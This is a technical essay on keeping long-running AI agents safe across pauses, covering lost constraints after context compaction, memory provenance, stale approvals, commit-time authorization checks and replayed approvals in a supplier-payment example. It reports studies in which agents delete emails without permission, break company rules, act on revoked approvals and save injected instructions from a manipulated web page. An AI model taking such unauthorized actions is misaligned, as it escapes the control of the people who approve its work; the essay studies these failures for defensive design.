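Unless the software adds timestamps, Monday's messages follow Friday's as though no time had passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people whether an agent should look something up again after a given gap or answer from what it already had. They compared models' choices with people's, giving equal weight to cases where people wanted a new lookup and cases where they didn't, so that guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50%.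 With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training on such cases was more promising.

A model can also have the current date and fail to use it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a saved conversation about an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, with notes on how to prepare. In the main comparison, the user returned 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. A good answer would reflect that the appointment date had passed and that nobody had recorded what happened.

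The study includes 940 responses from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, qwen3-vl-plus and hy3. All but qwen3-vl-plus showed their reasoning. When the prompt omitted the date, those four used a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses. Yet in 116 of 346 responses given after the appointment, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but treated the appointment as upcoming in its answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 58 of 87 responses and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84.

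Su and colleagues then compared three ways of supplying the time. An error here means that the answer treated a past appointment as upcoming.

| What the software added | Matched pairs | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The current date, in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| The result of a clock lookup | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| A statement that the appointment date had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

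The software should compare the dates itself and give the model the result. The model won't necessarily detect a long break more reliably than a short one. When the software supplied the clock reading, errors rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day break to 30 of 93 after a 120-day break.

When told that the date had passed, the models used words associated with a completed appointment in 102 of 189 responses, although nobody had recorded whether the user went. The count came from a simple word match, so it includes some cautious answers. If the invoice fell due on Sunday, the software should tell the model that the due date has passed and that it is unknown whether the invoice has been paid. Otherwise, the model might assume that somebody has already paid it.

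### Instructions lost in summaries

The saved conversation may also be incomplete. When a conversation gets too long for the model, many agents replace the older messages with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists compaction among the points where an agent's state can go wrong as software moves it between stores. The paper cites a finding that compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

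*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that limit how an agent may do a task. In one experiment, a user asked an email agent to suggest deletions but not to act yet. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

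The 17% is an average over very different methods, mostly tested on conversations of about 100,000 tokens with the constraint at the start. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of these constraints, so workflows that carry over a fixed window of messages may lose them too. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the prompt and the kind of conversation. Shorter conversations lost much less, and in one set of 10,000-token conversations about 90% of the constraints survived. In a separate test on 126 constraints from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

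Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after such a loss. Seven models never broke a company rule while it was visible, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. An analysis of five of the models found no violations when the summary kept the rule and violations in 38% of runs when it didn't. Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, far more than violations of general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. The model that writes the summary also matters. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

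The remedy is to keep constraints outside the text that the agent summarizes. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the software added after the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On test questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Chen restored the rules word for word after each compaction, which reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. Compaction also caused no additional violations when the rules were in the system message, which it left unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia add that the software should extract constraints from trusted user messages before the agent reads outside content, so that hostile text can't change the list.

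Restoring an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction, the email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions, possibly because "suggest deletions" had already become "delete" in the summary. A constraint such as "never pay an account that is not in the register" must therefore also be enforced outside the model.

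### Memories that lose their source

Many agents also condense conversations into short memories. Suppose the accounts agent reads an email announcing new bank details for the supplier, and the software stores "Supplier 207's account is 55120934". The number is copied correctly, but the memory doesn't show that it came from an unverified email.

A saved memory can imply more authority than its source had, which Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call *authority collapse* in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same fact or decision came from the user in one conversation and from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as a third-party report, in the other. They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and some memories showed authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations.

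Shah and Kathrotia also cite this figure. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority, 8.2% kept their limits, and the software left out the other 74.0%, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly every memory was faulty. The one combination without the fault had stored none of these claims.

When models received a memory without its source, they took the unauthorized action in 50.3% of cases, about as often as they completed the authorized version of the task. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the unauthorized rate only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorize reduced it to 5.8%, and the two together reduced it to 2.7%. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message behind each memory, and the software assigned the label based on the sender's role. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the number of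 authorized tasks completed went from 139 to 140.

Zhan and colleagues used a simple policy in which only the user's own statements could authorize an action. An accounts agent needs finer distinctions, because it reads both the supplier register and emails through tools. The company might accept an account number from the register but treat the same number in an email only as a reason to check.

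### Memory that changes during the wait

A paused agent may share its memory store with other agents that keep working over the weekend. If an agent that handles supplier emails writes the new bank details into shared memory on Saturday, the payment run may read them on Monday alongside its own messages from Friday, even if the memory log has a MAC.

*Always-On Agents* warns that a bad entry can spread quickly because each agent trusts the shared store. The entry may come from a single web page. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved instructions from it and later recalled them on other websites.

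*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking entries before agents share them and keeping memories private by default. It also warns that a store that only adds entries gradually fills with outdated and contradictory advice. *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes a design in which each entry lists its owner, who may read it, and the sources and earlier entries it is based on. The text of a memory alone can't show that someone has since withdrawn its source.

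A memory's link to its source helps only if the software follows it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines memories whose original record has been replaced by a newer one. The link still correctly shows where the memory came from, so the agent learns of the change only by checking that record again.

The software should save the version number of the shared memory when the run pauses, so that on Monday it can list every entry added, changed or removed since. Continuing with Friday's version would keep out false entries made after the pause, but also genuine corrections, so the software needs to compare the two versions. It should check new entries against the register before using them. All of Monday's reads should use the same version, since *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts consistency windows, the periods when agents may see different versions,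 among the properties that matter most in practice.

### What an abandoned branch can leave behind

A key-value (KV) cache stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the server doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each reply. Suppose the agent bases a plan on a suspicious email, the manager rejects the plan, and the application removes that branch from the conversation. If the application continues with the same cache, the removed text still influences the model.

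Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, audited 63 cases with seven open-weight models. In each case, an abandoned branch named the wrong recipient for a sensitive file. The model received the same final message with either the old cache or a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation. It sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. With the old cache, two models failed in all nine of their cases and three failed in none.

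The fault also appeared with LangGraph's own rollback function, in 25 of 45 cases with five models. LangGraph had correctly removed the branch from its messages, but it doesn't control the server's cache. In a separate test, a prompt telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14 of 45.

This can happen only if the application keeps a session's cache. Servers that look up cached results by the exact text of the current request aren't affected. Zhang and Yang list the effect on commercial providers' hidden caches as unknown. A run that restarts in a new process after 64 hours will normally rebuild its cache from the saved messages, so the risk is greater when the manager rejects a payment and the agent tries again a minute later. To prevent this, the application can start a new session, cut the cache back to the last valid message or restore an earlier copy.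 Each method worked in every case where the researchers tried it.

### Refreshing the run on Monday

The refresh depends on what the software saved on Friday. For each tool result, it needs the value, time, source, a version number or digest, and a mark showing how quickly the fact can change. Cheng and colleagues use three levels: low for things like regulations, medium for bookings and forecasts, and high for stock prices. The cost of a mistake also matters. A supplier rarely changes banks, but a payment to the wrong account is expensive, so the software should reread the account details every time.

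The best moment for the refresh is when the manager opens the request, before the approval card appears. The manager then decides on Monday's facts, and there is little time for them to change again before the payment. The software would:

1. load the verified saved state and start a new inference session from it;
2. work out how long the run has waited and which deadlines have passed, and list any outcomes that nobody has recorded;
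3. reread the changeable facts that the remaining steps depend on, and compare their versions and values with Friday's;
4. list the changes to shared memory since the pause;
5. copy the user's constraints, word for word, from their separate list into a part of the prompt that compaction leaves alone;
6. decide whether to continue, replan or ask again.

Comparing versions as well as values reveals a record that someone changed on Saturday and changed back on Sunday. For the supplier's payment, the software could give the model this note:

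> It is Monday, 09:00. This run paused on Friday at 17:00, 64 hours ago. Invoice 1182 was due on Sunday. The register listed account 40718825 on Friday and lists account 55120934 now. The pending proposal names the old account. The payment system shows no payment of this invoice, but nobody has confirmed whether the company paid it another way. The user's instruction still applies: do not email the supplier before the bank confirms the payment.

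What happens next depends on what has changed:

| What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No relevant change | Continues and shows the manager the payment |
| A new contact person at the supplier | Continues with the payment but has the agent replan the email |
| A payment of invoice 1182 on Saturday | Cancels the pending payment and has the agent replan the remaining steps |
| A new bank account | Has the agent make a new proposal and asks the manager about it |
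| No answer from the register | Waits, rather than relying on Friday's account number |

Software can make most of these decisions by comparing fields. A model is useful for reading free text, such as the email about the merger. If it finds a possible problem there, the software should ask the manager rather than let the model change the payment.

In this case the account has changed, so the agent should write a new plan from the refreshed facts instead of editing Friday's. An edited plan could easily keep something that depends on the old account, such as a draft email telling the supplier where to look for the money. The new approval card shows both account numbers and where the new one came from, so the manager can call the supplier on a known phone number before approving.

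## Checking that the approval still holds when the action runs

The manager approves the corrected payment on Monday at 09:05, but the company sends its payments to the bank in one batch at 11:00. Before the batch goes out, the supplier's record can change again, the manager can withdraw the approval, or the finance director can lower the manager's payment limit. The software checked the supplier's record and the payment limit before it showed the approval card, but those checks are about two hours old by 11:00.

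### A gap that grew from milliseconds to days

Programmers know this fault from operating systems as *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it still held. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the classic Unix case in *Atomicity for Agents*. A program with high privileges calls `access` to check that a user may read a file, then calls `open` to read it. Both calls refer to the file by name, and someone can make that name point to a different file between the two calls. One remedy is to get a fixed reference to the file early and use it for every later step. Another is to combine the check and the use in a single system call, which leaves no time for a change.

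The gap between two such calls is a tiny fraction of a second. A browser agent leaves a gap of several seconds, because a model has to read the page and choose the next click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents on pages that changed during this gap. In one test, the agent could buy a ticket for up to $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. Every agent failed at least one kind of test. The researchers' fix monitors the page and checks it again just before the click, which cuts the gap to roughly a tenth of a second but can't remove it, because an agent can't freeze a web page.

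Waiting over the weekend for the manager's decision makes the gap more than 100,000 times as long as a two-second pause. An attacker has to time a change precisely to exploit a gap of milliseconds, but over a weekend an ordinary business change is enough to make the approval out of date. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found four recurring root causes, including authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". Only two of the 39 papers study TOCTOU itself.

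### Why shorter gaps left most of the problem

One of those two is by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. They started from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools, and kept the 66 that suited their purpose and needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of these, they found a step that read something and a later step that assumed it hadn't changed. They then tried three countermeasures on an agent using GPT-4o:

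- **Prompt rewriting.** A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and marked pairs that could form a risky check and use. The software halted a run when it met a marked pair. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
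- **Tool fusing.** The software joined marked pairs into single tools, so the model didn't have to think between the two calls. The average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five over 66 tasks.

Lilienthal and Hong attribute the weak effect of rewriting to the tasks' explicit wording, which left the planner little choice of tools. The monitor missed most cases because it evaluated pairs of tools without access to the request or the plan. Fusing depended on the monitor, so it couldn't protect pairs the monitor missed. Even a fused tool leaves a gap of 0.08 seconds in which an outside service can change.

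Fusing doesn't work for the supplier's payment, because the manager's decision has to come between the lookup and the transfer. The software has to repeat the check at the end of the wait, inside the operation that releases the payment.

### Conditional writes

A *conditional write* is a change that the receiving system makes only if a stated condition still holds, usually that a version number hasn't changed. Suppose the register raises a supplier's version number whenever anyone edits the record, and the manager approved the payment when the record was at version 8. The payment request then includes the condition "only if the record is still at version 8". The receiving system checks the version number and, if it matches, makes the payment in the same indivisible step.

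Many systems already support this. Web requests can carry such a condition, and Fielding and Reschke (2014) recommend it in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* to stop one client from overwriting another's update. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, stores a serial number in each saved plan. It compares that number with the latest state before applying the plan, according to the HashiCorp forum answer *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

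However, a version number covers only the record it belongs to. If the manager withdraws the approval at 10:00, the supplier's record stays at version 8 and the payment still goes through. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, demonstrated the same weakness with a refund. After the software had checked everything, they changed the refund policy but not the order. A conditional write that checked only the order's version let the invalid refund through in all 100 trials. When the condition also checked the policy's version, the write failed in all 100. The trials repeated one sequence of events, so they confirm how the mechanism works but don't estimate how often such changes happen.

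### Five conditions at the moment of payment

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out a fuller rule called *commit-time authorization*. It applies at the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold the action. At that moment, five conditions must hold:

| Condition | For the supplier's payment | How it can fail by 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
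| Live grant | The manager's approval is in force | The manager withdraws it |
| Current premises | The supplier's account is the one the manager saw | The supplier changes banks again |
| Completed dependencies | Any required second approval has arrived | The batch starts before the second manager answers |
| Binding to the effect | The outgoing payment is exactly the approved one | Someone has changed the amount |
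| Permitted path | Run 5531 is still the active run for this invoice | Someone has cancelled the run, but its process is still working |

Comparing digests, as described earlier, covers the fourth condition. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) measured how much that check achieves alone. A program changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions between approval and execution, which made 4,403 of them invalid. Software that checked only at approval time executed all 4,403. Binding the approval to the exact action reduced the share of invalid actions executed to 60.5%, and checking only the surrounding state and authority reduced it to 39.0%. With both, the software executed none of the invalid actions and all 5,899 valid ones.

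Shu's method did worse on a wider set of attacks by other researchers, letting through 25% of the invalid effects. Some of those attacks broke conditions that the method didn't record, such as where a piece of data had come from. Lyu and colleagues found a similar limit when they randomly deleted recorded links between crucial facts and the actions that depended on them. Deleting 10% of the links let through about 10% of the invalid actions. The reliability of a last-moment check therefore depends on how completely the action's premises were recorded beforehand.

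Santos-Grueiro adds that all five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose one manager approves the payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. The record moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the payment but then withdraws. Software that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (the first manager's) and an approval for the current version (the second manager's), so it pays even though no live approval covers version 8. To prevent this, each piece of evidence includes the identifier of the approval it belongs to. If one approval meets every condition, the payment can go ahead even when another has lapsed.

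### When approvals and payments live in different systems

Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a gate in front of the service that performs the action. It collects signed statements from the systems that own each fact and selects one complete justification. This check is provisional because a fact can change a moment later, so the service has to check again in the same transaction that performs the action.

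Checking that the approval still holds is fairly simple if the company keeps its approvals, supplier register and payment queue in one database. A transaction locks the relevant rows, tests the conditions and marks the payment as released. If a condition fails, the transaction changes nothing.

With a separate approval service, the manager could withdraw just after the payment service has asked whether the approval is live. CommitGate handles this with a *reservation*, a permission that works once and expires quickly:

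1. The gate finds a valid approval and requests a reservation.
2. The approval service checks the approval again. It then issues a reservation that names the approval, the exact payment, the versions of the supplier record and policy, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The payment service checks these details and uses up the reservation in the same transaction that releases the payment.

If the manager withdraws approval after the second step, the reservation still works until it expires. If its lifetime is τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the payment service can use it no later than τ + 2ε after issue. A reservation that lasted all weekend would make the approval impossible to withdraw, but it needs far less time than that. Between separate cloud machines, the whole procedure typically took about 57 milliseconds. With sixteen workers acting on separate records, more than 99% of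 attempts finished within a 300-millisecond limit.

In tests with separate approval and ticket services, a version check on the ticket let through all 30 changes whose approval had ended. Querying the approval service again just before the write stopped the 15 changes whose approval had already ended, but missed the 15 whose approval ended immediately after the query. The reservation stopped all 30 changes.

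A bank transfer can't be part of the company's own transaction, so the payment service should release each payment immediately before sending it. The service should also be the only component that holds the bank credential, because otherwise another program could pay without these checks.

### A warning to the agent is not enough

Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain's standard approval software with five models. The test had a ticket's owner change it while the agent was waiting for approval. Of 25 runs, 23 reached that point, and LangChain executed all 28 of their approved writes although the approvals no longer covered them. The model did not run between the change and the execution, so a more careful model would have made no difference. In matching runs with the added check, the software refused all 28 writes. After the refusals, four of the five models reread the ticket in all 20 of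 their runs, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

Other tests did give the model a chance to notice. The table shows how many of 36 runs completed the task through an unauthorized action on a service that didn't check authority itself.

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A status tool it could use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
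| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

A notice helps if it arrives in time, but 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because the agent sent the write with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. Agents can also use a status tool, but GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of these models that usually did.

An agent can succeed by ordinary measures while acting on permission that has been revoked. In a coding test, agents running on three models tried to publish fixes to a production system after the owner had revoked permission. When the service checked only the code's version, all 12 publications went through, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service checked whether permission was still valid, no publication to production went through, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a separately approved staging system, as its instructions allowed.

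The tasks were synthetic, and the protected services applied the same rule that the researcher used to judge them. The count of zero unauthorized actions therefore shows that the software enforced the rule, but not that a company would write the right one. Security advisories for 17 fixed flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code provide some evidence from real products. In five of these, something had changed between approval and execution. OpenClaw, for example, ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action that ran. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is elsewhere.

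### Which changes need a new approval

If every edit to a record cancelled the approval, the manager would have to approve many payments twice for no reason. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a *version conflict*, in which something the agent read has changed, from a *decision conflict*, in which the change removes the reason for the action. Their example is an £80 refund that waits for approval under a limit of £100:

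| Change during the wait | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| Someone corrects the record to say the product has no defect | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

In tests, cancelling the action on every version change stopped all the invalid refunds and similar actions, but it also sent every harmless case back for replanning. Rechecking only the conditions that the change affected stopped the same invalid actions and let all the harmless cases proceed. The developers supplied the rules and the correct answers, so the tests don't show how well a company could identify its own conditions. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) reports a similar drawback to strict rules. When 20% of inputs changed, a strict rule completed only 80.1% of transactions,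 while checking the action against current facts recovered some of the rest.

Each version number should cover as little data as possible, so that unrelated changes don't invalidate an approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models proposed two writes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both at version 7. The first write raised the version to 8, which invalidated the approval of the second. If a supplier's version number also changed with every payment, paying one of two approved invoices would invalidate the approval of the other. Giving the bank details their own version number avoids this.

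The sources disagree about whether an approval still holds when a value changes and then changes back. Under Lyu and colleagues' rule, the approval remains valid if its conditions hold again. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) requires a new decision because the earlier change stays in the log. The stricter rule suits bank details, since a brief change of account may be a sign of fraud, but for a contact name it would only waste the manager's time.

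Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an *approval*, a person's or agent's recorded decision, from an *allowance*, the software's current permission to act on it. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays on record as valid when it was made, but the software cancels the allowance and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, this design caught 15 approvals that had become invalid, 14 of them before the action ran. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so almost any later check would have done better.

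### Withdrawn approvals, lost authority and new rules

An approval also depends on the reviewer's authority. Bhadane and colleagues describe a junior underwriter who can use the approval screen but lacks the seniority to approve cover for an $8.2 million property. The software should therefore check the reviewer's limit both when the answer arrives and when the action runs. If the manager approves the payment at 09:05 and changes jobs at 10:00, the approval was valid when given, but the company has to decide whether it still holds. The safer default is to hold the payment for the manager's successor. If the company has suspended the manager on suspicion of fraud, it should cancel all of the manager's approvals for actions that haven't run.

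A new policy should also state whether it applies to payments already approved but not yet sent. If neither the old nor the new version clearly applies, Bhadane and colleagues pause the action. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that budgets change as other payments go out. With $5,000 left, two payments of $4,800 would both pass a check made before either is sent, so the software has to reserve or deduct the money in the same step that releases the payment.

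Withdrawing an approval can also fail to stop the action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a controller can cancel a task, revoke its access token and see its process exit while a message already in a queue still triggers the action. The remedy is a *fence*, a rule at the receiving service that refuses anything relying on the old permission. In the paper's small test suite, a late action still took effect in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new permissions. With fences in place, the service rejected the late action, even after a restart.

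The company's "withdraw" button should therefore update the record that the payment service checks. The screen should show "stopped" only after that service confirms it, and "unknown" if no confirmation comes. Cancelling a run should also close its open approval requests. Otherwise a manager might approve a cancelled payment from an old notification. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this and found that four of the five agent programs it tested wait indefinitely for an answer.

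Permissions can also outlast the work they were for. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes this problem and proposes that software withdraw permissions when a subtask ends. An approval for invoice 1182 should likewise end when someone closes the invoice, even if the approval's expiry time hasn't passed.

### Choosing an expiry

An expiry limits the damage from changes that nobody thought to check. If the premises change at a constant rate λ, the chance that at least one has changed after T hours is

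P(T) = 1 − e^(−λT).

At an assumed rate of 1% an hour (λ = 0.01), the chance of a change is about 1% after one hour and 47% after 64 hours, since 1 − e^(−0.64) ≈ 0.47. We also assume that a wrong payment loses the full $4,800 and that asking again costs $20 in staff time and delay. For the last column below, we assume that the check at payment time catches 95% of the changes.

| Age of the approval | Chance of a change | Expected loss without a check | Expected loss with the check |
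|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 0.25% | $12 | $0.60 |
| 2 hours | 2.0% | $95 | $4.75 |
| 8 hours | 7.7% | $369 | $18 |
| 24 hours | 21% | $1,024 | $51 |
| 64 hours | 47% | $2,269 | $113 |

It is worth asking again once the expected loss exceeds the cost of asking. For a loss L, a cost c and a check that catches a share q of the changes, this happens after

T* = −(1/λ) · ln(1 − c / ((1 − q)L)).

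The check raises T* from about 25 minutes to about 8.7 hours. An approval that expired at 09:15, as in the earlier record, would miss the 11:00 batch. With a good check at payment time, the company can keep the approval valid until 11:15 and still expect to lose less than it would spend on a second request.

The expected loss depends heavily on the assumed rate of change. If the approval depends only on the supplier's bank account, and a supplier changes banks once every five years on average, the expected loss after 64 hours is about $7 even without a check. But an approval usually depends on several facts. If they change independently, their rates add up, so ten facts that each change at a rate of 0.1% an hour are as risky as one that changes at 1%.

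The rate is unlikely to be constant either. Office staff make most of their changes during working hours, so a quiet weekend may carry less risk than a busy Monday. In "Approved Too Late", Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, and tested whether the verdict on a proposed action would be the same some steps later. After eight steps, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts had changed, depending on the system. In two systems the share was already near 48% after one step and barely changed afterwards, while in another it rose from 16.5% to 32.7%. These steps don't correspond to hours in an office, but the results show that an approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it still holds.

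Shraga and colleagues instead set the expiry by dividing a value's distance from its limit by its recent rate of movement. The $4,800 insurance claim is $200 below its limit, so if estimates move by about $50 a day, the approval would last four days. In the simulations, this method cut the share of approvals that had become invalid after eight steps to at most 1.8%, down from between 3.4% and 24.7%, though part of the gain may come from letting fewer approvals through. The method also fails when a value jumps, as when the claim rose by $2,400 at once.

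Asking again can delay the action by much more than the minute it takes to click. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that when people repeatedly reviewed agents' code, their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and they approved a larger share. A second request could delay the supplier's payment by a day. If missing the batch added an $80 late fee, asking again would cost $100, and even without a check T* would rise to 2.1 hours. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests also lead people to grant broad standing permissions. When an approval does expire, the new card should show what has changed since the last decision, or that the software found no change, so that the manager doesn't have to review the whole payment again.

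## Making one approval work only once

The manager's approval at 09:05 should lead to only one payment of $4,800. The payment service uses up its reservation when it releases the payment at 11:00, but the approval remains valid until 11:15. If the agent asks for the same payment again at 11:01, the approval service can find the same approval and issue another reservation.

### Three ways to spend an approval twice

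A reservation is one kind of *token*, a piece of data that lets its holder carry out an approved action. Many systems mark each token as used, but this doesn't stop every kind of reuse:

| What happens | Example | Effect of marking tokens as used |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presents an old token again | A copy of the 11:00 reservation arrives at 11:01 | The service rejects it |
| The software issues a fresh token for a spent approval | The agent asks again and gets another reservation | The new token is unused, so it passes |
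| Two workers take up one approval together | Two processes find the approval at 11:00, before either has marked anything | Both see an unused token, or each gets its own |

If two workers hold the same token, the service can stop one of them by checking the token and marking it as used in a single indivisible operation. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to AP2, Google's payment protocol. In AP2, an agent pays by presenting a mandate, a signed token that sets the terms of the payment. The protocol doesn't require anyone to check whether an agent has used a mandate before. In simulations under heavy load, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while one that also recorded each mandate's nonce and checked its context stopped all of them. The second verifier took about 3.8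 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

However, the nonce identifies the mandate, not the user's decision. If the software issues another mandate for the same decision, that mandate has its own nonce, so it passes.

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined AP2 and three other payment protocols using Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. Among other things, they checked whether one credential could cause several payments. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, not all of them about repeated payments. They concluded more generally that steps that are each valid can still produce a wrong result together.

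Khan splits consume-once into two requirements. At most one resume may use an approval, and a repeated resume must have no effect on the outside world. Counting only payments can miss a breach of the first requirement. Suppose two resumes use the manager's approval, but the bank recognizes the repeated payment and ignores it. The company has paid the right amount, but its records show two uses of one decision, which would confuse an auditor.

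### Why the decision can arrive more than once

The manager's answer can travel from the approval screen to the paused run as a webhook (a web request that one service sends to another when something happens), through a callback token that the workflow issued when it paused, or as a message to the workflow, which Temporal calls a Signal or an Update.

In each case, the sender waits for a confirmation. If none comes, it can't distinguish a lost message from a lost confirmation. Not resending could leave the run waiting forever, so most services send the message again, an approach called *at-least-once delivery*.

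The usual remedy is to give each message an ID and discard any message whose ID has already arrived. Twilio's *at least once delivery* documentation adds that the receiver should still answer a duplicate with a success code, or the sender will keep retrying. Nylas' *Handle duplicate webhook deliveries* recommends checking and recording the ID in one atomic write, since two retries can reach different servers in the same millisecond. The receiver should first verify the message's signature so that it never stores an ID from a forged request.

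If the server records the ID and then crashes before saving the manager's decision, it will discard the retry and lose the approval. Saving the ID and the decision in one database transaction prevents this. Microsoft's *Handling external events* describes one storage option for Durable Functions that does this with a SQL database. With other storage, the same approval event may arrive twice after a restart or crash, so Microsoft tells developers to include an ID and remove duplicates themselves.

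Durable Functions also keeps events that arrive when the run isn't waiting for them. In Microsoft's example, the approval is an event named "Approval" with the value `true`. If a run asked for two approvals under that name, a duplicate response to one request could stay stored and then count as the response to the other. Microsoft recommends unique event names. Including the approval request's number in the name would prevent this mix-up.

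Temporal's *Handling Signals, Queries, & Updates* explains that its server removes duplicate Updates by their ID, while developers have to remove duplicate Signals in their own code. According to *Can a workflow receive signals more than once?*, a thread on Temporal's forum, duplicate Signals occur only in rare cases. Two details matter for approvals:

- Temporal gives each Update a random ID unless the developer sets one. If the manager clicks twice and the application sends two Updates, they have different IDs and both get through. The application should use the ID of the approval request instead.
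- The server removes duplicate Updates only within one execution. When a long-running agent starts a fresh execution, its code has to carry over the list of answered requests.

A callback token can't serve as a permanent identifier for the manager's decision. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes a workflow that pauses for up to a year until an outside system returns a token. If the task times out, AWS generates a new random token. According to AWS's *SendTaskSuccess*, an expired token and a token whose task has already closed produce the same error. If an application sends the manager's approval, loses the reply and tries again, this error doesn't show whether the approval went through. The application should check the status of the original run before starting a new one, because if it wrongly assumes that the token expired, the supplier may get paid twice.

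Two clicks on the same approval card can produce two separate messages with different IDs, so removing duplicate messages won't catch the repeated decision. The software therefore needs to give the decision its own identifier when it creates the card, so that every click on that card carries the same one.

### Counting uses of the decision

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, use the term *semantic replay* for using one approval more often than the user allowed, even if each token works only once. Their system, CapLease, prevents this by counting uses of the approval instead of uses of tokens. It identifies an approval by three things:

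- **The action, σ.** This combines the user who has the authority, a digest of the operation, a digest of its complete arguments and the target resource. For the supplier's payment, these are the manager, the payment tool, the payee, account, amount and invoice number, and the company's operating account. The digests use a canonical form.
- **The confirmation event, e_u.** This is the manager's authenticated answer to one approval card. If the application resends the answer, e_u stays the same.
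- **The budget, b.** This is the number of times the action may run, which is 1 for the payment.

CapLease stores each approval as a database record, with a uniqueness rule on the pair (σ, e_u). If the agent asks for the payment again, the database returns the existing record, so the request creates no new budget. If two processes try to create the record at the same moment, only one succeeds.

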